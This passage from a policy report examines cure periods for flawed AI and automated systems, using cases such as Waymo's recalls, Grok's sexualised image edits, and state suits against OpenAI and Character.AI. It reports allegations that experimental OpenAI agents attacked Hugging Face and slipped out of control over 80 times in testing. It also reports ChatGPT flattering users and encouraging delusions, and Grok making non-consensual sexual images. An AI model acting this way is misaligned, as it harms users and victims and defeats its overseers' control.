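To calculate a failure rate, officials need to know how often the cars encountered a stopped school bus. Austin's 19 violations would be a failure rate of 1% over 1,900 encounters, but 0.01% over 190,000. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many stopped school buses each of its cars had encountered. Neither appears to have published the answer, and NHTSA has not published the total number of incidents either.

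### Waymo's case

When Waymo announced the recall, it said that the update had "meaningfully improved" its cars' performance, according to Shepardson (2025), in *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*. *Waymo to issue software recall over how robotaxis behave around school buses* reports that the company also claimed its cars were now better than human drivers in this respect. That claim is quite plausible, since five other vehicles passed the same bus on January 12, four of them while the Waymo car was waiting. But one morning in Austin is not enough to compare failure rates. Being better than human drivers would also not cure the flaw, because Texas law requires every driver to stop.

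Waymo reported no collisions connected with the flaw that led to its recall. (NHTSA is separately investigating a January 2026 accident in which a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California.) The lack of reported collisions counts in Waymo's favour, but collisions are a poor way to judge the repair because a car can pass hundreds of buses illegally before a child steps into its path.

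The lack of citations since March is better evidence. The 12 citations that Waymo linked to the flaw came in about seven weeks, or 1.7 a week. If Waymo received none in the roughly 20 weeks of school between the end of March and early November 2026, the rule of three puts the new rate below about 0.15 a week, less than a tenth of the old one. Assuming that officials issued citations as readily as before and that Waymo hadn't changed where or when it drove, we could infer a large improvement without knowing the number of encounters.

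However, if citations stopped only after March, that would not be good evidence that the November 2025 update worked, because a later change to the software or to the remote workers' instructions might be the reason. NHTSA's query may clear this up, since it covers the causes of the incidents after the update.

### Keeping cars off the freeway

Waymo handled another flaw more cautiously. In April 2026, six of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix, and Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made some operational changes. On May 18, seven more cars entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between traffic cones. The next day Waymo restricted freeway driving again, this time until it could find and address the root causes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the dates.

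Waymo notified NHTSA of a recall on June 12, before it began installing a repair. It started updating the software on June 16, began returning to freeways on June 25, and had updated all its driverless cars by June 29. In the meantime, Waymo protected people on freeways by keeping its cars off them. It had taken a similar approach to an April recall over flooded roads, when it limited driving in bad weather and changed its maps as an interim remedy while it worked on a final one. NHTSA told Waymo to amend its report once it had the final remedy.

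But the freeway repair did not last, or at least did not cover enough cases. Waymo's cars had at least eight more incidents with closed lanes from October 1 to November 6, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. Waymo updated its software on November 6 to reduce the risk, but a few days later three more cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis, citing closed freeway*.

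Waymo stopped driving on freeways nationwide and filed a new recall on November 19, while it was still working on the remedy. It reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had now taken its cars off freeways twice that year before it had a final repair.

Austin's school district had asked Waymo to do something similar in 2025 by halting its cars during certain hours until the repair was ready. If Waymo had agreed, its cars could hardly have passed the city's school buses on their normal runs, but they would also have been unavailable at the busiest times of day. A freeway ban is less disruptive because a robotaxi can often take another route. Waymo may also have been more confident in the school-bus update than the later incidents justified.

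After the first freeway recall, Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, argued in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that such failures call into question how Waymo validates quick repairs. Koopman also asked whether a greater reliance on machine learning had made the repairs harder to get right, a question that Waymo's recall reports don't settle.

### What an official would have known on day 60

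If a state had applied a 60-day cure rule like the one in Texas's AI law, and an official had sent Waymo a notice on October 17, 2025, the day NHTSA opened its inquiry, the deadline would have been December 16. The Texas law itself was not yet in force, and none of its prohibitions concerns passing school buses.

By then Waymo could have sent an impressive cure letter. It had found a specific cause, changed the software in every car, and filed a detailed report with a federal agency. The main evidence against a cure would have been the violation on December 1. An official who required only reasonable steps to prevent a repeat would probably have closed the case, but one who required the violations to stop would have kept it open.

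The figures from Austin would have looked encouraging too. Between the end of the update and December 16 there were about 16 school days, allowing for a week off at Thanksgiving. At the old average of 1.5 violations a week, the district should have recorded about five. It seems to have recorded one, since its count had risen only from 19 to 20 by January, when Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) reported it. If violations occur independently, the chance of one or none at the old rate is about 5%. The official would have had fairly good evidence that the update had helped, but no evidence that the cars would keep stopping. The car that asked the remote worker drove past the bus 27 days after the deadline.

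A different start date could have changed the outcome. If the official had sent the notice on November 20, the date of the school district's letter, the deadline would have been January 19. The incidents of January 12 and 14 would have happened by then, so the official could have rejected the cure. At least one of the cars had stopped as it should, but the NTSB did not publish its account of the remote worker's mistake until March 3, so the official might have concluded that the software update had failed. Under a 30-day rule starting on October 17, Waymo would have missed the deadline by one day.

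A 60-day rule would have worked no better for the freeway problem. If an official had sent a notice on May 19, when Waymo restricted freeway driving for the second time, the official would have had to decide by July 18. By then, Waymo had updated every car and had been back on the freeways for three weeks. The eight incidents that led to the next recall began on October 1, two and a half months after that deadline.

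## Grok's image restrictions and the tests that followed

Waymo had to find out why its cars drove past school buses before it could fix them. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could have simply switched off image editing the day people on the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. Instead, it restricted the feature in stages during January 2026, and testers still got sexualised images of real people from other parts of the product.

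### From launch to restrictions

Desmarais reports in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* that xAI launched an image generator in the summer of 2025 with a "spicy mode" that could produce adult content. According to a lawsuit described by Rankin (2026) in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, xAI gave all users tools to generate and edit images in December. Users could then upload a photo of a real person and ask Grok to change the person's clothes or pose.

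The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok published at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women on X in nine days, according to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that at least 23,000 images were child sexual abuse material.

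X first put the responsibility on users, warning at the start of January that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to National Technology's *UK watchdog investigates X over Grok sexualised image abuse*. On January 9, xAI began requiring a paid subscription to generate or edit images on X. People could still make pictures without subscribing in the separate Grok app, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). The fee reduced the number of people who could use the function but did not protect people in photos that subscribers uploaded.

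On January 14, xAI announced "technological measures" to stop "the Grok account" from editing images of real people in revealing clothing. The change applied to everyone on X, including subscribers. The Grok account is the one that posts on X, so the announcement did not cover the Grok app or website. Bloomberg Law's headline, *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026), left out that limit. An official who received the announcement as a cure letter could easily have missed the limit too, even if every word was true.

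### What regulators demanded

Regulators gave the companies days to respond, where a US cure period would have given them one or two months:

- **India:** On January 2 the IT ministry told X to stop the images immediately, audit how Grok handled prompts, penalise offending users and report back within 72 hours. That made the deadline January 5, according to The Wire's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology orders X to remove obscene content* (2026). X got two more days and replied on January 7. The government found the reply long but short of detail about what X had removed and what safeguards it planned, according to Sinha (2026), in *India Cautiously Locks Horns with X Over Grok ‘Undressing’ Controversy*.
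- **United Kingdom:** On January 5 the communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), gave X until January 9 to explain how it was protecting users. X met the deadline, but Ofcom opened a formal investigation on January 12. It called the measures of January 14 "a welcome development" and kept investigating.
- **Malaysia and Indonesia:** Both countries temporarily blocked Grok over the weekend of January 10 and 11.
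- **California:** The attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter on January 16 and gave it five days to show that it was acting.
- **European Union:** The European Commission said it would "carefully assess" the new restrictions. On January 26 it opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

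The Indian and British deadlines were for explanations, which a company can write much faster than it can repair a model. Each regulator could still act on a poor answer. X later removed images, deleted 600 accounts and "accepted its mistake", according to government sources in Storyboard18's *After MeitY notice, X takes down obscene Grok content, deletes 600 accounts*. These steps dealt with images and users X already knew about, but Grok could still make new images for other people.

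### One fix, several products

Vergnolle counts three variants of Grok, and people could reach it through X, its own app and its own website. xAI's restrictions also depended on the user's country, so a fix that worked in one place could be missing in another.

The clearest improvement was in Grok's public posts on X. Reuters reporters found that the account was no longer producing the same flood of sexualised images, although they did not publish a count. These posts were also the easiest for outsiders to check, since anyone on X could see them.

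On January 19 the European non-profit AI Forensics found that users could get around the restrictions through Grok's website or Grok Imagine, its image and video tool. The group also analysed 2,000 user conversations and found that an "overwhelming" majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. This second finding is weaker evidence that the fix failed, because xAI offered adult content as a feature and Desmarais does not report how many of the images showed real people.

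When Euronews asked for a sexual image the next day, Grok declined and wrote that xAI had installed content blocks. One refusal doesn't show that the blocks work, and neither does Grok's statement, since a chatbot can generate such a statement whether or not it is accurate.

The country-based blocks are the hardest to judge. X promised extra restrictions in places "where such content is illegal", but didn't name the places. A tester would need to know which countries were covered, try the product from each one, and know the local law on the date of the test. In Britain, for example, sharing an intimate image without consent was already illegal in January, but creating one became illegal only on February 6.

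Regulators' powers can stop at the same boundaries. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Online Safety Act generally doesn't cover images a chatbot makes without searching the internet, unless they are pornographic or users can share them with each other through the service. Ofcom could investigate X, but not the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. X could therefore have satisfied Ofcom while people kept making the same images in the Grok app. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, opened an investigation into X and xAI that covers how they developed and deployed Grok.

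### What the reporters found

Nine Reuters reporters tested Grok after X announced the restrictions, as Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* reported on February 3. The six men and three women, based in the US and the UK, uploaded fully clothed photos of themselves and one another. They asked Grok to show the person in sexually provocative or humiliating poses, and described the subject as a friend, colleague or stranger who had not consented. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* gives the results:

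| Dates | Requests | Sexualised images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 14–16 | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| January 27–28 | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the 45 successful requests in the first round, the reporters warned that the subject was particularly vulnerable. In 17, they said the images would be used to degrade the person. An image generator usually can't tell whether somebody in a photo has agreed to an edit, but the reporters included that information in these requests.

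Reuters also tried identical or nearly identical prompts on ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, which produced no images. It did not publish how many prompts it gave each rival, but even 20 refusals in a row would put a product's failure rate below about 14%, well under Grok's.

X and xAI did not answer questions about whether they had changed Grok between the two rounds. xAI repeatedly replied, "Legacy Media Lies".

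### Whether Grok improved between the rounds

The share of requests that produced a sexualised image fell by 14.4 percentage points. To see whether chance could explain this, suppose Grok had not changed and had the same failure rate in both rounds. The best estimate of that rate, p, is 74 images from 98 requests, or 75.5%. The standard error, which measures how much the difference between the rounds would typically vary by chance, is then:

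√(p × (1 − p) × (1/55 + 1/43)) ≈ 8.8 percentage points

The fall is about 1.6 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about one time in ten. A 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 32 points to a rise of about 3. The tests are therefore weak evidence that Grok improved.

Even this calculation is generous, because it treats the requests as independent when some were follow-ups in the same conversation. One reporter asked for an image of a shy colleague, got it, and then got more extreme ones after adding that the colleague had been abused as a child.

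Grok produced no sexualised image for 24 requests in the two rounds, but these weren't necessarily all refusals. It described the request as inappropriate in only seven cases. In others it gave no response or a generic error, or made a picture of somebody else. If Grok had more technical faults in late January, its safeguards would appear to have improved.

The reporters had no comparable test from before January 14, so their figures can't show how much the restrictions achieved. The published totals don't separate American from British users, which leaves the country-based blocks untested. The reporters chose requests that a safe product should refuse, so 67% is not the failure rate for ordinary image editing. They did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so some of the images may have been legal.

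But the reporters got 74 sexualised images of people who had not consented, and a single one would have disproved any claim that Grok had stopped making them. A regulator could run the same kind of test within a few days of receiving a cure letter.

### The cases by December 2026

In February, Ofcom announced that its researchers would use their own accounts and devices to audit X and Grok on X over the following weeks, according to Digital Policy Alert. By October 14, nine months into the investigation, Ofcom had not issued even a provisional decision. It had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026).

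One part of the British case went much like an ordinary cure. Ofcom noticed that, under specific conditions, accounts without a verified age could see pornography that should have been behind an age check. X changed this immediately after Ofcom raised it. Ofcom then set the matter aside without deciding whether X had broken the law, though it can return to the issue if new information emerges. The fault was narrow enough to describe, and an official could check the fix by logging in with an unverified account.

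The European Commission had not reached a decision by December 3, according to Vergnolle. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports on the risks of its service had assessed Grok. One had classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Officials therefore have reason to be cautious about relying on X's own account of a repair.

An EU ban on "nudification" systems took effect on December 2 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Companies must have adequate technical safeguards before they put such a system on the market (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). But the ban covers intimate body parts and sexually explicit acts (The Brussels Times, *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect*, 2026), so it might not apply to the bikini pictures that Reuters obtained.

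In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that Grok's platform still hosted such images. That doesn't show that Grok was still making them, but blocking new requests doesn't remove the pictures of earlier victims that are already online.

On November 23, Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies under their consumer protection laws. The states allege that the companies disregarded safety in building and launching Grok, according to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

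### An unwanted tendency or a chosen function

Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, argues that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature". The lawsuit alleges that the companies removed standard protections and marketed spicy mode to attract users to a lagging product. SpaceXSI, the AI subsidiary of Musk's SpaceX, blames "bad actors" who found ways to misuse the tool, and says it acted promptly to tighten protections.

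The company's position has some merit. Nobody wrote a rule telling Grok to put a crying colleague in a bikini. The ability to redraw clothing comes from training, and a general image editor will have it whether or not its developers want it used this way. Grok also refused some requests while granting similar ones, as one would expect from a learned tendency or a patchy filter. To that extent, the failure was emergent, meaning that nobody designed it.

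But xAI chose to let everyone on X edit photos of real people, and on January 9 it chose to keep the feature for subscribers. The rivals' refusals suggest that much stronger safeguards were available. Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, and argues that the company removed the safeguards or never built them. The evidence that xAI made a product choice is therefore strong, whatever the model had learned by itself.

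From January 9, leaving image editing available to subscribers was a decision by xAI, even if the original flaw had been an accident. By then xAI knew what people were doing with the function, and it had just shown that it could take it away from most users on X at once. A supporter of cure periods could object that every flaw is a choice in this sense, because a company always chooses to release its product, as OpenAI did with the update that made ChatGPT flatter people. The difference is what the company knew and could do about the flaw. OpenAI began withdrawing its update within days of noticing the problem, while xAI kept image editing available to subscribers after it knew about the misuse.

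Existing cure rules handle this distinction unevenly. Colorado's exception for knowing violations would fit, but the state's AI act doesn't cover image generators of this kind. Texas bans deepfake systems, but the ban's "sole intent" test would probably exclude Grok.

xAI could reasonably have needed months to build an editor that recognises real people and reliably refuses to sexualise them, and Reuters's second round of tests suggests that two weeks was not enough. That supports giving xAI more time for the repair, but it didn't need a finished repair to stop the harm. If it had received a 60-day notice on January 2, its deadline would have been March 3. At the earlier rate of 200,000 images a day, Grok would have published 12 million more by then.

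If xAI had withdrawn the function, users would have lost one way to edit photos for a while. Waymo accepted a larger inconvenience when it kept its cars off freeways until it had a repair. xAI could have switched image editing off and taken as long as it needed to fix it, so a cure period would only have added permission to leave it on in the meantime.

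## Regulators that require proof of a fix or allow no cure

Some regulators require evidence that a correction works, and others can go to court without first allowing time for a correction. Vehicle recalls are one alternative to a cure period, and the table compares five more.

| Rule | What starts it | Time allowed | Proof required | If the company fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | A complaint, a fault or an inspection | No fixed number of days | Records showing that the correction works and does no new damage | A warning letter, seizure or a court order |
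| EU high-risk AI systems | The provider or a regulator finds a breach or a risk | At most 15 working days after a regulator's order | Enough to satisfy the regulator | A ban, withdrawal or recall, and fines |
| EU general-purpose models | Monitoring, a complaint or an expert alert | Set case by case | Documents, and sometimes the regulator's own tests | Fines, restriction, withdrawal or recall |
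| State consumer protection suits | An attorney general suspects unfair or deceptive conduct | Usually no guaranteed time | Whatever the court orders | Penalties and an injunction |
| US Federal Trade Commission orders | A settlement or a ruling | Often 20 years of supervision | Reports, tests or sworn statements | Penalties or contempt of court |

### Checking a correction to a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that diagnoses or monitors patients. When a manufacturer learns of a fault, it has to look for the cause and correct the fault. For decades the FDA's rule also required the manufacturer to confirm that the correction worked and did not harm the finished device. In February 2026 the agency replaced its own wording with an international standard, ISO 13485, which requires similar checks and action without undue delay.

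The first check would catch a repair that didn't work, and the second would catch one that made the model worse at something else. A company that retrained a model because it missed one kind of tumour would have to test whether the model now found that kind and still found the others. Texas's AI law doesn't require either test.

The manufacturer does the checking, and FDA inspectors can read its records. If they find serious problems, the agency can send a warning letter, and the company is usually asked to reply within 15 working days. That deadline is for a plan and an explanation, so the repair can take longer. The FDA may later send a second letter closing the matter, but under its published policy officials must first verify the corrections, usually by inspecting the company again, rather than rely on the company's statement that it has acted.

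Requiring proof doesn't guarantee that companies produce it. Poor procedures for corrective action have long been among the most common problems that FDA inspectors record. Inspections are also expensive. Colorado's legislators gave the attorney general less than half of one employee's time for the state's AI act, which would not be enough for many inspections.

### Approving an update in advance

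A device manufacturer normally needs the FDA's permission again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for a learned model that the manufacturer wants to retrain every few months. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan, which lets a manufacturer make specified future changes without a new application. The FDA's guidance for AI devices asks for three parts:

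- a description of the planned changes;
- a protocol covering the data, the retraining, the tests, the scores needed to pass and the way the update will reach users;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes.

If an update fails the tests in the protocol, the manufacturer shouldn't release it.

The FDA gave a hypothetical example in a 2019 discussion paper that led to these plans. Software in an intensive care unit reads a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer expects to retrain it on data from more patients to reduce false alarms without missing more emergencies. If the new version achieves this under the agreed protocol, the manufacturer can release it. But if the retrained software can also predict an emergency 15 minutes ahead, and the manufacturer wants to advertise that, the manufacturer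 has to apply again because the plan doesn't cover this new use.

Suppose the plan required 95% confidence that the software catches at least 95% of emergencies. A new version could pass by catching all of 59 recorded emergencies not used in its training. A test that allowed one miss would need 93. The manufacturer would have to choose the test's size in advance, because otherwise it could keep adding cases until the result looked good enough. Agreeing on the test beforehand also prevents a company from running 14 tests and reporting the best one.

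The FDA used this approach in February 2020, when it authorised Caption Guidance with a plan for future changes to the product. Caption Guidance uses AI to help medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart.

A plan is easiest to write for a product with one function, such as an alarm, because the manufacturer knows which errors matter and can collect examples of them. OpenAI could have written a similar plan for flattery in ChatGPT only if somebody had thought to test for it before the April 2025 update. A plan also can't serve as approval to repair a flaw that nobody expected. After a complaint, it would be useful mainly because it had already specified which existing behaviour a repair must not damage.

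### Europe's deadline for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including hiring, lending and many medical devices. If a provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, has reason to think that a high-risk system breaks the Act's rules, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, depending on the problem. Withdrawal stops the company from supplying the system to more customers. A recall also requires systems that customers already have to be returned or put out of use.

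National regulators can order the same steps. They set the deadline, which can't exceed 15 working days or any shorter limit in another EU product law. That is about three weeks, compared with more than eight in Texas. If the company doesn't do enough in time, the regulator must restrict, ban, withdraw or recall the system. A regulator can also order a company to address the risk from a system that complies with the Act. This avoids much of the difficulty in Texas, where a dangerous flaw may break no rule because nobody intended it.

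Three weeks would often be too short to retrain a model and test it properly, but it is long enough to switch the model off until the provider repairs it. Switching off hiring software would also burden employers, who would have to sort applications some other way.

The Act is less clear about what proves that a correction worked. It requires an appropriate level of accuracy, but doesn't set a failure rate that every hiring model must meet. If the repair substantially changes the system, the provider has to repeat the assessment it did before selling the system. For many high-risk uses, including hiring, the provider does that assessment itself. If a system keeps learning after its release, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment don't require another one, much like changes under an FDA plan.

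Most of this is untested. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in the same amendments that banned nudification systems. The new dates appear to be December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. These match the latest start dates allowed under the European Commission's November 2025 proposal. Regulators therefore have little experience to show whether 15 working days is a realistic deadline for correcting a learned model.

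### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

The Act sets separate rules for the models behind chatbots. Their developers have had duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that publishes a guide to the Act. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

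This delay served one purpose of a cure period by giving every company a year to learn the rules. But it was a one-time delay, and a company that breaks the rules in 2028 will have no automatic right to another 60 days.

The Commission can demand documents, and it can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can order testing when a company's information is insufficient, or to investigate "systemic" risks, meaning serious, wide-reaching risks from the most capable models. The developer has to provide access. This is an advantage over Texas's rule, because a company can't end the inquiry by saying it has never measured its failure rate.

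After a test, the Commission can ask the company to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also lets the Commission accept a company's commitments to reduce a systemic risk and make them binding. The company then avoids further action, as it would after a cure, but the Commission can enforce the commitments.

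A panel of scientists outside the Commission can start the process by sending an alert, and the Commission's AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. A business that builds a product on someone else's model can also start it by complaining about the developer. The pharmacy with the bromide problem could do this if it operated in Europe, but it would have to suspect a breach of the Act and not just a bad answer.

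That condition would exclude many flaws. For most developers, the duties under this part of the Act concern documentation, copyright and a summary of the training data. Developers of models with systemic risk also have to test the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. One piece of bad advice about salt would probably not qualify as a systemic risk, so the Commission's strongest powers might not apply to it.

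### Eight states sue OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. The suits are separate but share lawyers and long identical passages, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were harmful. Their examples include dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions and help with suicide.

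The states suing OpenAI want civil penalties, data deletion, and injunctions that could stop advanced AI testing until the company meets specific safeguards, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*. They also want to restrict self-improving models unless someone can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). This demand might require more evidence than anyone can provide, and a judge who granted it would have to say which tests count.

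An order also might not fix the model, because the suits are partly about what OpenAI told people. Zweifel-Keegan lists five groups of claims in Arizona's suit, and three concern deception:

- false statements about safety, suitability for teenagers, human oversight and app store ratings;
- failing to tell users about designs that make them dependent, such as flattery;
- failing to secure its test environments, which led to hacking incidents that it hid from consumers.

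OpenAI could answer some of these claims by correcting its marketing or adding disclosures, without changing how ChatGPT behaves. The other two groups are allegations that the product is unfair. One is that OpenAI designed a dangerous and addictive product without adequate testing or age checks, and the other is that it offers unlicensed and often inaccurate medical, legal and accounting advice. OpenAI would probably have to change the product to settle those.

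### Notice without a right to cure

Some of the laws behind these suits require a form of notice, which is different from a chance to cure. Idaho's law comes closest to offering that chance. The Idaho Legislature's *48-606. Proceedings by attorney general* normally requires the attorney general to write to a company before suing and give it a reasonable opportunity to sign an agreement. The attorney general can skip this step by finding in writing that the delay would seriously impair the law's purposes. It is unclear whether Idaho gave OpenAI this opportunity or skipped the step.

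The company can't end an Idaho case just by reporting a fix. It can sign an "assurance of voluntary compliance", in which it agrees to stop the practice without admitting a violation. The Idaho Legislature made such an assurance enforceable as a court order, so a company that breaks it can be held in contempt. The other option is a consent judgment, which a court has to approve. It can include compensation for consumers and penalties of up to $5,000 for each alleged violation.

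Idaho's approach would deal better with a flaw that comes back. If a chatbot repeated its advice about bromide four months after the company signed an agreement, Idaho could go straight to the judge, whereas Texas might have to send a new notice. But the agreement would need to say how many failures, on what kinds of questions, would breach it.

Montana's consumer protection law requires at least 20 days' notice before a hearing on an injunction, according to Counsel Stack's *30-14-111. Department to restrain unlawful acts* (2026). This gives the company time to prepare a defence, but fixing the problem doesn't cancel the hearing. In Arizona, the attorney general only has to give the notice that ordinary court rules require, under the Arizona Legislature's *44-1528. Remedies; injunction; other reliefs; receiver*.

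Montana has also accused OpenAI of breaking the state's privacy law by collecting children's data and precise locations without consent. The Montana Legislature's *30-14-2817. Enforcement* (2023) would have required the attorney general to send a notice and wait 60 days before bringing this claim. That requirement ended on October 1, 2025, a little over a year before the lawsuit. The attorney general can now sue immediately for up to $7,500 per violation, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *Big Sky Bigger Privacy*.

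### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI responded that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and would keep adding to them. It acknowledged that "no system can be perfect" and said it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company" (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

OpenAI has a reasonable point about consistency. Florida had already sued in June, so nine state courts could reach different conclusions about many of the same claims. One court might order a test that another considered unnecessary, and OpenAI's competitors would not have to run it, whereas a cure rule applies to every company it covers.

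OpenAI could also argue that it had already acted, since in August 2026 it introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations. All the incidents in the lawsuits may have happened before then, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). If the states had been required to offer a cure period, OpenAI might have presented this version as its cure.

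The states replied that the current version may be no less dangerous. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews products for children, reported in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended. It urged OpenAI to limit ChatGPT to adults until the company had a safe version for teenagers. A court can hear experts from both sides and order more tests before deciding who is right, while an attorney general with only a cure letter would have much less evidence.

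But a court may take years. Forty-two attorneys general took part in litigation against Meta in 2023, and Fortune reports that the company agreed to stronger protections for children in an $18 billion settlement in August 2026. A judge can act sooner by granting a temporary injunction, but Florida didn't ask for one against OpenAI until September 28, nearly four months after it sued, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026). A 60-day cure period would have ended in about half that time, and if OpenAI had made an effective repair within it, users would have been better protected than they were by a pending lawsuit.

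California's later suit shows that evidence can be hard to get even with legal powers to demand it. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents.

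OpenAI has said that its review found nothing close to the Hugging Face attack. This could be true even if the figure of 80 is right, since most of the incidents may have been minor. But officials can't judge that without the details. A company that takes days to notice its own failures also can't reliably say that it has cured them.

### An order that outlasts the case

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, often issues orders that last 20 years. One of its clearest orders about a learned model concerned Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters between 2012 and 2020. In December 2023, the FTC alleged that the system had produced thousands of false matches, and that staff had followed, searched or accused innocent customers as a result. In one five-day period, a single photo allegedly triggered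 more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores. The FTC also said Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it or tracked false matches afterwards. Rite Aid disputed the allegations and described the system as a pilot in a limited number of stores.

The settlement banned Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for security. It also required the company to delete the photos it had collected and any models or algorithms built from them. If Rite Aid later used another automated system to identify customers by their physical features, it had to assess the risks, including inaccurate results, before launch and regularly afterwards. It had to stop using the system if it couldn't control those risks.

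Deleting a model removes the need to prove that it behaves well, because a deleted model can't make mistakes. A regulator still has to trust that no copies remain, and FTC deletion orders usually rely on the company's sworn statement. Deletion is also a drastic remedy for a product as widely used as ChatGPT.

Little is publicly known about how well Rite Aid complied. It had stopped using facial recognition in 2020 and closed its last stores in October 2025, less than two years after the settlement, so the testing requirements may never have been used. The FTC also alleged that the company had violated a 2010 order on protecting customers' personal information, which gives some reason to doubt its compliance. A long order lets officials punish a later failure only if someone looks for it.

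The FTC may be preparing to look more closely at chatbots. Zweifel-Keegan wrote that on the day the eight states sued, the agency reportedly sent OpenAI and Anthropic each a demand, more than 50 pages long, for documents about security incidents and safeguards. These requests for information don't show that the agency had decided to bring a case.

### Character.AI's promises in bankruptcy

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities or therapists. Several states began investigating it after a 2024 lawsuit alleged that its chatbots had contributed to a child's suicide. The company later restricted minors' access to some features, and then went bankrupt. Those restrictions would probably have been the main part of any cure letter.

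On October 14, 2026, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in Character.AI's bankruptcy case. They warned that the company's restrictions were incomplete, that no one could force the company to keep them, and that users might get around them or a buyer might reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They asked that any sale include protections for children and consumers, and reserved the right to challenge one that didn't.

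A buyer would have a commercial reason to remove the restrictions, since teenagers were part of the audience it was paying for. The repair would have depended on a decision that a new owner was free to change, even if everything Character.AI had said about the repair was true.

A binding order could prevent this if it covered whoever bought the business. Kentucky has asked for a permanent injunction in its own suit against Character.AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. An injunction would let officials enforce the restrictions without proving again that the chatbots were harmful. The bankruptcy court might still have to decide which duties passed to the buyer, so the states had good reason to raise the issue before a sale.

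Regulators can also undo their own orders. In 2024 the FTC ordered Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool, to stop offering a service that generated customer reviews. A year later, under new leadership, the agency set the order aside.

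## How a cure rule for model behaviour could be written

Legislators could keep cure periods but borrow from these stricter systems, for instance by requiring evidence that a repair works and does no new damage. How much evidence they should require depends partly on what a cure period is for, which people have debated since the first state privacy laws.

### The case for cure periods

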